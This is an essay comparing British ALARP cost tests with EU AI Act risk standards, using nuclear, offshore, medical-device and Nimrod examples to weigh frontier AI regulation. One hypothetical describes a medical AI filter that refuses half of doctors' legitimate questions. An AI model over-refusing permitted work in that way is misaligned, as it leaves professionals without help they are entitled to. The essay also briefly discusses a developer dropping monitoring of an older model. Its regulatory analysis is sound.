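The Court dismissed the case in June 2007. It held first that the directive did not make employers liable for accidents that were not their fault. It then considered whether the British wording reduced the employer's duty. The Commission had conceded that the duty did not require zero risk, and that some risks might be too small to need any precautions, but it never clearly explained what the duty required. It lost because it had the burden of proof, which in British cases usually falls on the employer.

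The Court therefore did not decide that a cost test was compatible with the directive, though both sides tended to read the judgment that way. HSE announced in *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) that the Court had upheld a key element of British law. ETUI-REHS, the research institute of the European trade unions, complained in *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers' health and safety* (2007) that the ruling let financial considerations limit the duty.

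The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Paolo Mengozzi, went further than the judges. He recommended dismissing the claim, but *Being reasonable* (McDonald, 2007) reports that he thought a defence based on anything more than technical infeasibility was incompatible with the directive. If the Court had adopted that view, British employers would have faced a standard much like the one now in Article 9.

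### Reducing risk "as far as possible"

The Commission had more success with medical devices. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how EU law required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", while the international standard they followed, ISO 14971, treated this as similar to ALARP. After the Commission objected in 2010, the 2012 European edition stated that manufacturers must reduce all risks as far as possible, with no "room for economic considerations".

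The bodies that certify devices soon complained that manufacturers no longer knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to consider the economics of risk in a separate document. This suggests that some companies still weighed cost but no longer showed the certifiers that they were doing so. That is probably worse than an open comparison that somebody can challenge.

A 2017 regulation settled part of the dispute. Manufacturers must now reduce risk as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". For example, the maker of an electrosurgical tool does not have to lower the tool's power so far that it stops working.

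The device rule is nearly the opposite of HSE's approach, under which a company can count its own costs but not most of the benefits that other people lose. Suppose one safety filter for a medical AI model would cost £500m, and another would cost almost nothing but block half of all legitimate questions from doctors. Under the device rule, the developer could refuse the second filter, but it could not refuse the first merely because of its price. Under HSE's rule, the developer might be able to refuse the first, but it could count the second filter's effect on doctors only through its own lost business, unless the filter created a new danger to patients.

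### The argument for ALARP in the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act borrowed "as far as possible" from device law but left out the definition. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued against this in 2023, while the text was still under negotiation, and proposed ALARP as a possible compromise.

They reasoned that a developer can always add one more safeguard, so "as far as possible" sets no point at which to stop. In practice, they expected developers to stop at the state of the art, which technical standards bodies and large technology companies would mostly determine. Google, for instance, had just announced that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI. If the legal standard followed the leading companies' practice, commercial pressure on them could lower the standard for everyone.

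They also argued that the public loses something when safety measures add expense, since an expensive diagnostic tool may never reach patients. If a company stated its comparison openly, people could at least see how it had weighed that loss. They thought that ALARP's bias towards safety, which can grow with the risk, suited AI's rare but very grave dangers.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino took seriously the objection that a cost test asks engineers to make political judgements about other people's rights and safety, often before anyone has used the system, when their employer profits if they underestimate the risk. They also took seriously the objection that a demand to reduce risk "as far as possible" at least signals that regulators will not tolerate recklessness. They proposed that regulators guide these judgements and that the people affected have a say in them. This is more convincing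 for the high-risk systems they were writing about than for frontier models, because a hiring tool's errors can be counted after a year of use, while a frontier developer may have no data on the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent.

Laurent Vogel of ETUI-REHS argued against any cost test during the British litigation. In the HESA Newsletter (2007), he objected that such a test puts a price on workers' lives, above which an employer need not protect them. His longer article, *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive*, gives the example of *Latimer v AEC* (1953), in which a film of oil made a factory floor slippery. The court did not require the employer to keep workers out until the danger had gone, because of the cost of closing the works. A test of technical feasibility alone would have required the employer to do so, since an owner can always close a factory. Vogel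 also complained that British employers could use scientific uncertainty to limit their liability in civil claims, which would be a serious weakness in any law on frontier AI.

British unions disagreed about whether he was right. UNISON, one of the largest, said employers used the wording as an excuse for doing little or nothing. But an official of Prospect, the inspectors' own union, said the wording had never limited inspectors' ability to act against an employer, and blamed weak enforcement on a shortage of inspectors and low fines. The official's evidence deserves considerable weight, because inspectors would be the first to notice if companies regularly defeated them with arguments about cost. It does not show what happens when a company decides a precaution is too expensive and no inspector ever visits.

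EU lawmakers rejected both "as far as possible" and ALARP. The final Article 9 uses the European Parliament's phrase "technically feasible", but drops the Parliament's requirement that companies "reasonably" judge the remaining risk acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that the Parliament's phrase would be workable only if other provisions softened it. The main softening provision that survived limits Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce. A provider facing a feasible but ruinously expensive change would probably have to rely on that limit.

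### Three cases compared

The British and EU standards would often lead to the same safeguards. They are most likely to differ when a safeguard is new or very expensive, or when nothing available works well enough. The British column below uses a disproportion factor of 10.

| Case | British test | Article 9 | Article 55 with the Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap safeguard that nobody uses yet | Must adopt | Must adopt if technically feasible | May be able to refuse if the risk is already acceptable |
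| Costly safeguard that every leader uses | May refuse if the cost is over 10 times the benefit | Probably must adopt | Must adopt if the risk is unacceptable without it |
| Best known methods are inadequate | Must withhold the model unless that costs over 10 times the benefit | Unclear | Must not release |

Suppose researchers publish a method that would cost a developer £1m a year and prevent an average of £5m of harm. In Britain the developer must adopt it, even if no rival uses it, because the cost is only a fifth of the benefit. *Catastrophic Liability* describes an American case from 1932 with the same logic, in which operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, although such receivers were not yet common. The court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo.

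The Code's definition of "state of the art" demands more than accepted practice, which should prevent every developer from waiting for the others to improve their evaluation methods first. But the British test is stricter when a developer has already judged its remaining risk acceptable. If that risk is £20m of expected harm a year, for example, the Code does not clearly require the developer to spend £1m to reduce it to £15m.

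Suppose the leading developers all pay for a second model that checks every answer for dangerous content. Each year, the same check would cost a smaller developer £200m and prevent £8m of harm. Because the cost is 25 times the benefit, the smaller developer would be allowed to leave the check out in Britain, unless a regulator has recognised it as good practice.

Under the Code, the company's best argument would be that its model is less capable and belongs in a lower risk tier. Because the tiers are based on capabilities, that argument would fail if the model were as capable as the leaders' and the check prevented less harm only because the company had fewer customers. Spending £200m to prevent £8m of harm looks wasteful, and the company could probably reduce risk more by spending the money elsewhere. A supporter of the EU approach could reply that nobody knows that the figure is £8m, and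 that a common rule stops companies from competing to produce the lowest estimate of harm.

**No adequate safeguard.** Suppose a model still has a 1% yearly chance of causing 100,000 deaths after every known safeguard has been applied. At £2.5m a death, the expected harm is £2.5bn a year. If withholding the model would remove this risk, a British developer would have to withhold it unless doing so cost more than £25bn a year. A regulator might also have a separate upper limit on risk, as HSE does.

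If EU law required only state-of-the-art safeguards, the developer could release the model, since it already uses the best methods available. The Code, however, allows release only if the risk is acceptable, whatever would be lost by withholding the model. The developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, so the Commission might first have to show that criteria allowing a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths were inadequate. Article 9 is less clear, because it might not cover a risk that no design change can reduce. German officials applying the Kalkar standard would have to refuse a licence.

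## Has the test worked in the industries that use it?

British workplaces have become much safer since 1974, and Britain compares well with other countries. This weakens the objection that a law with a cost test must leave people badly protected, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement the test produced. Some critics think the test makes nuclear companies spend heavily on trivial risks, while others point to organisations that produced the right documents but missed a fatal danger.

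### Deaths at work

In Great Britain, 495 workers died in work-related incidents in 1981. The number fell to 217 in 2005/06 and 126 in 2025/26, according to CIR Magazine's *Workplace deaths near historic lows in Great Britain*. The latest figure is provisional but is the lowest for any year outside the pandemic. HSE's *126 workers died in work-related incidents in 2025/26* gives a rate of 0.37 deaths per 100,000 workers, or about 1 in 270,000.

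Part of the fall in the death rate came from changes in the economy. HSE's report for 2018/19, quoted in myosh's *UK key workplace safety statistics released by HSE*, mentions a shift from mining, manufacturing and other heavy industry to services. Such a shift can lower the death rate even if no job becomes safer. Suppose 5 in every 100,000 workers in heavy industry die at work each year, compared with 0.2 in services. If heavy industry's share of jobs falls from 30% to 10%, the national rate drops from 1.64 to 0.68, a fall of nearly 60%.

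The 1974 Act also set up HSE and protected people in many workplaces that earlier laws had missed. But "reasonably practicable" was already in the mining law of 1911 and the Factories Act of 1961, so a comparison of deaths before and after 1974 mostly measures the effect of other changes.

More recent figures are also hard to attribute to the test. HSE's *124 workers killed in work-related accidents in 2024/25 (RIDDOR)* describes the fatal injury rate as broadly flat for about a decade, excluding the pandemic years. A duty that becomes stricter as safeguards get cheaper should have kept lowering the rate. Perhaps firms had already made most of the cheap improvements, or too few expected an inspection.

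Industries under the same test also have very different safety records. Agriculture, forestry and fishing had 8.09 deaths per 100,000 workers in 2025/26, or about 1 in 12,400. This was no better than the 1 in 13,000 recorded in 1999/2000, although with only 22 deaths the rate can vary widely from year to year. The wording of the duty cannot explain why work in this sector stayed so dangerous while work as a whole became safer.

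In July 2026 HSE published its first comparison with 35 countries of both the level and the trend of fatal injuries, according to Forbes Solicitors' *HSE publishes latest work-related fatal injury and mesothelioma death statistics* (2026). CIR Magazine reports that Great Britain remains one of the safest places in the world to work. So a country can combine a cost test with safe workplaces. But countries differ in their industries, their inspectors and the deaths they count, so a national ranking cannot isolate the effect of the legal test. A better study would compare similar plants under different standards.

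Accident figures also miss diseases that develop slowly. HSE found that yearly deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, rose about tenfold between 1974 and 2012, largely because of heavy exposure decades earlier. Judged by those deaths alone, the Act would seem to have failed badly. Partly for this reason, History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*, an assessment of the reforms behind the Act, uses seven indicators of injury and illness. Some of them start far too late for a comparison with 1974, such as the series for working days lost, which begins in 2001/02.

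### Disasters are too rare to count

People who want the test for frontier AI are mainly worried about catastrophes, and yearly death counts are a poor guide to those. In July 1988, an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people, more than now die at work in Britain in a year. The 1974 Act's general duties had not been enough to prevent the disaster, and after a public inquiry the government made offshore operators produce safety cases.

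The nuclear industry has a better record. ONR (2025) told Fingleton's taskforce that the regulatory system had kept the public safe from nuclear hazards for over half a century. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose 20 reactors run for 50 years, which makes 1,000 reactor-years, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year. The chance of getting through the whole period without one is:

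(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%

Even if the yearly chance of an accident killing 100 or more people were 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times ONR's limit, the nuclear industry could easily have had no such accident. Its record is therefore weak evidence that the risk is within the limit, and a few years without an AI catastrophe are even weaker evidence that AI risk is low.

Academic research does not show whether the test has worked. In the journal *Safety Science*, Sujan (2016) cited studies that found a lack of evidence on how well safety cases work as a tool for regulators. It is hard to show that anything prevents very rare accidents, so this lack of evidence does not mean that safety cases fail. A safety case is also only one way to show that a risk is ALARP, so even a good study of safety cases would not isolate the effect of the test.

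### The nuclear industry's complaints

Fingleton's evidence is more specific and mostly concerns cost. He accepts that the British nuclear industry has an excellent safety record, but he calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and considers regulation a central reason.

His first example is ONR's objective for the radiation dose that a site gives anyone outside it, which was 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year when he wrote. (ONR has since proposed 0.1.) The figure comes from a short calculation. HSE treats a 1 in a million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable, and regulators assume that each millisievert adds 0.005% to a person's lifetime chance of dying from cancer:

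0.0001% ÷ 0.005% per mSv = 0.02 mSv

| Exposure | Dose |
| --- | --- |
| ONR's objective for a person off the site | 0.02 mSv a year |
| One transatlantic flight | 0.08 mSv |
| Limits that Canadian and Japanese operators typically plan for | 0.1 to 0.3 mSv a year |
| Legal limit for a member of the public | 1 mSv a year |
| Average person in Britain, from all sources | 2.7 mSv a year |
| Average person in Cornwall, where there is more natural radon gas | 8.3 mSv a year |

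The average person's annual dose of 2.7 mSv is therefore 135 times the objective, and nearly all of it comes from nature and medicine. On the same assumption about cancer, that dose carries a risk of about 1 in 7,400, above HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Either the assumption exaggerates the danger of small doses, as some scientists believe, or people judge a risk from a company quite differently from a natural one. The second explanation is a fair reason to set a stricter standard for companies, but it does not justify this particular objective.

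ONR's predecessor also tightened its dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk from radiation had hardly changed. Defenders of the objectives point out that inspectors are meant to use them only to decide when to stop pressing for further improvements. Fingleton replies that companies and regulators treat them as targets.

Two other examples come from ONR's assessment of a Japanese boiling water reactor. The designers added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit, the saving is 0.0001 mSv a year. Suppose 10,000 people near the plant each avoided that dose for 60 years:

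0.0001 × 0.005% × 10,000 × 60 = 0.003 deaths prevented

At £2.5m a death, the safety benefit of the filters is worth £7,500. With a disproportion factor of 10, the most the company would have had to spend is £75,000, and filters for two parts of a nuclear plant would surely cost far more. So the designers could probably have refused them under the existing test.

The other dispute was over a pool for spent fuel on the reactor's operating deck, which is normal for this type of reactor. Some inspectors objected, citing a rule at Sizewell B that limits lifts to 30 centimetres, although Sizewell B has a fundamentally different design. They suggested alternatives, some of which would have increased the risk. One was a ramp that would have needed a 230-metre-long structure and a new layout for the whole site. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the company had spent a good deal of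 time and money on the argument.

A company can win such an argument, as the Atomic Weapons Establishment did when it saved £94m on earthquake protection. Fingleton thinks most companies don't try, because giving in looks cheaper than a dispute with the regulator. He did not publish the evidence behind his case studies, partly so that people could speak openly, so it is hard for others to check how typical the cases are.

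### How the regulator and campaigners reply

ONR conceded to the taskforce that industry or regulators had in some cases interpreted the duty in a way that led to disproportionate results. At Sellafield in the 1990s and 2000s, both the site and the regulator became too bureaucratic and sometimes too cautious, and they over-engineered solutions for some of the most hazardous old facilities. Senior people from the main organisations then agreed on a common goal and challenged the slowest and most elaborate plans. ONR reports that this brought some of the work forward by decades, so the excessive caution had been prolonging the danger as well as raising costs.

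ONR's *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* (2025) also acknowledged that companies rarely challenge the regulator's decisions. ONR had commissioned an independent review of its culture from Alliance Manchester Business School, which found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion.

But ONR does not accept that it is generally disproportionate. In its 2024 survey, 72% of stakeholders agreed that it acts proportionately. The survey had only 150 responses, and companies reluctant to argue with their regulator may also be reluctant to criticise it in a questionnaire. Still, the result does not suggest widespread discontent in the industry.

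The campaigners against looser rules object to the danger of nuclear power and to the government's denial of any trade-off. Neither objection is a reason to keep the filters or the ramp. Both are more relevant to the dose objectives, where a higher figure could mean slightly more radiation for people who live near a site.

### A safety case that missed the fire

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling in flight, run back along the fuselage and met a very hot air duct. The danger lay in the aircraft's design, and it is quite possible that no part failed.

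The Nimrod's safety case, completed by 2005, was the best chance to find this danger. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes what went wrong:

- The safety case credited the area with a fire detection and suppression system that did not exist.
- Its writers thought the hot duct was in use only when the engines started, but crews routinely used it throughout the flight.
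- They treated the duct as insulated, although the insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places.
- They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling, the second most likely source of the fuel, at one in a million flying hours. By 2006 the operational aircraft were having about one leak a fortnight.

The contractor left more than 30% of the Nimrod's hazards unclassified and 40% unresolved, and the independent reviewers did not stop it. Everyone involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they thought they were only writing down what they already knew.

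The Military Aviation Authority concluded that the safety case had not reduced the risks to ALARP. The comparison of cost and risk had little to do with the failure, because people cannot weigh the cost of removing a hazard they have not noticed. A stricter test than gross disproportion would have failed in the same way.

In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told the nuclear industry that the military's safety case system had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. His review had recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", because a writer who sets out to show that an aircraft is safe will tend to find that it is. He also criticised safety cases for being too long and costing far more than the issues deserved. Fingleton makes a similar complaint about nuclear safety cases, and wants companies to shorten them and write them for their own use. ONR calls producing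 safety cases something of a cottage industry, in which some suppliers have an incentive to make them complicated. A company can therefore overspend on its safety case without learning enough about its risks.

Weak assessments also occur outside the armed forces. HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* uses 26 case studies to illustrate mistakes that HSE staff had encountered. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists faults that HSE has found in poor safety cases, including hazards that nobody studied, assertions in place of argument and poor treatment of software.

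The manual also summarises a warning from Tim Kelly of the University of York about the "apologetic safety case". A company writes such a case after finishing the design, when changes are very expensive, and has to explain why each defect is acceptable. A frontier developer that first assembles its safety case around release is in the same position.

### Taking protection away

A company can also use the test's arithmetic to justify removing a safeguard it already has. Suppose a gas detection system on an oil platform breaks. Repairing it would cost £600,000, and the system prevents an average of £20,000 of harm a year.

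| Years the platform has left | Harm the repair would prevent | Cost ÷ benefit | Result with a disproportion factor of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | £400,000 | 1.5 | Company must repair |
| 2 | £40,000 | 15 | Company may refuse |

If companies could argue this way, an old platform would lose its safeguards one by one as they broke, even though old equipment is often the most likely to leak. Engineers call this argument "reverse ALARP". *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), published by the offshore companies' own trade association, Oil & Gas UK, rejects it because if the company once installed the safeguard, good practice must include repairing it. The company may do without the safeguard only if the original reason for it has changed, for example because the hazard has gone. HSE also expects relaxations to be exceptional.

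The ban gives companies a reason to resist new safeguards, because one that turns out to be useless, like the reactor filters, may be very hard to remove. The problem would be worse for AI developers, who have no accepted standard to rely on.

An AI developer short of computing power could easily want to make a reverse ALARP argument for switching off the system that monitors an older model and using the capacity for a new one. Under the offshore rule, it would have to show that the older model no longer posed the danger that had justified the monitoring, and the price of the computing power would not be a good enough reason.

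### What the test needs in order to work

The British record suggests that the test works best where accidents of the same kind happen often. Falls from height killed 31 workers in 2025/26, about a quarter of all worker deaths from workplace accidents, so firms and inspectors know a lot about how people fall and how to prevent it. AI-assisted fraud and hacking are common enough for developers to learn from in the same way, but engineered pandemics and loss of control are not.

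Incident data also have to reach the people who write the safety case. The Nimrod's maintenance crews knew about the leaks, but the people writing its safety case did not ask them. In an AI company, the staff who investigate misuse may know about failures that the safety case team has never heard of. No British rule written for frontier developers requires them to report near misses to anyone outside the company.

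The test also works better when the technology is stable and its use is predictable. The Military Aviation Authority explains that in commercial aviation the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline can each make a separate safety argument, because everyone understands how airliners operate. Military aircraft need a single safety case from the operator, covering the whole system, because their work is so varied and dangerous. A general-purpose model is more like a military aircraft, except that its developer may have millions of customers and no single operator to write the safety case.

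Frontier models also change much faster than what British safety regulators usually assess. ONR hopes to reach decisions on reactor designs within two years if the technology is mature and the company submits good evidence. It finds that unstable designs are one of the main causes of delay. A frontier model could be obsolete before an assessment that long was finished. An AI regulator would have to assess the developer's general methods in advance and use the time before each release to review what had changed.

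ONR has had some success with AI in a narrower setting. In 2023 it and the Environment Agency ran a "sandbox" on two possible uses of AI in the nuclear industry, where companies and regulators could test ideas without a formal application. Sellafield used the work to develop a computer vision system that could save more than £100m. But Sellafield knows what that system is for and where it will run, so its engineers can list most of the ways it might fail.

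Finally, somebody outside the company has to be able to challenge its figures. The Military Aviation Authority warns that safety cases cannot work if the reviewers are less skilled than the writers, and in the fuel pool dispute the inspectors applied a rule from the wrong design. For frontier models, the AI Security Institute and private assessors depend on the access a developer agrees to give them. The inspection powers the government proposed in October 2026 would help if Parliament passes them.

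An assessor with access to the model can test how easily people get round a safeguard, but to judge gross disproportion, the assessor also needs to know which other safeguards the developer considered, what each would have cost and why the developer rejected it. That information is in budgets and internal discussions, which companies guard closely.

Leading AI developers would probably not share the nuclear industry's reluctance to argue with its regulator, because they have money, lawyers and a strong commercial reason to resist delay. A regulator would be more likely to struggle because the developer had more specialists and had built the only tools for measuring the risk.
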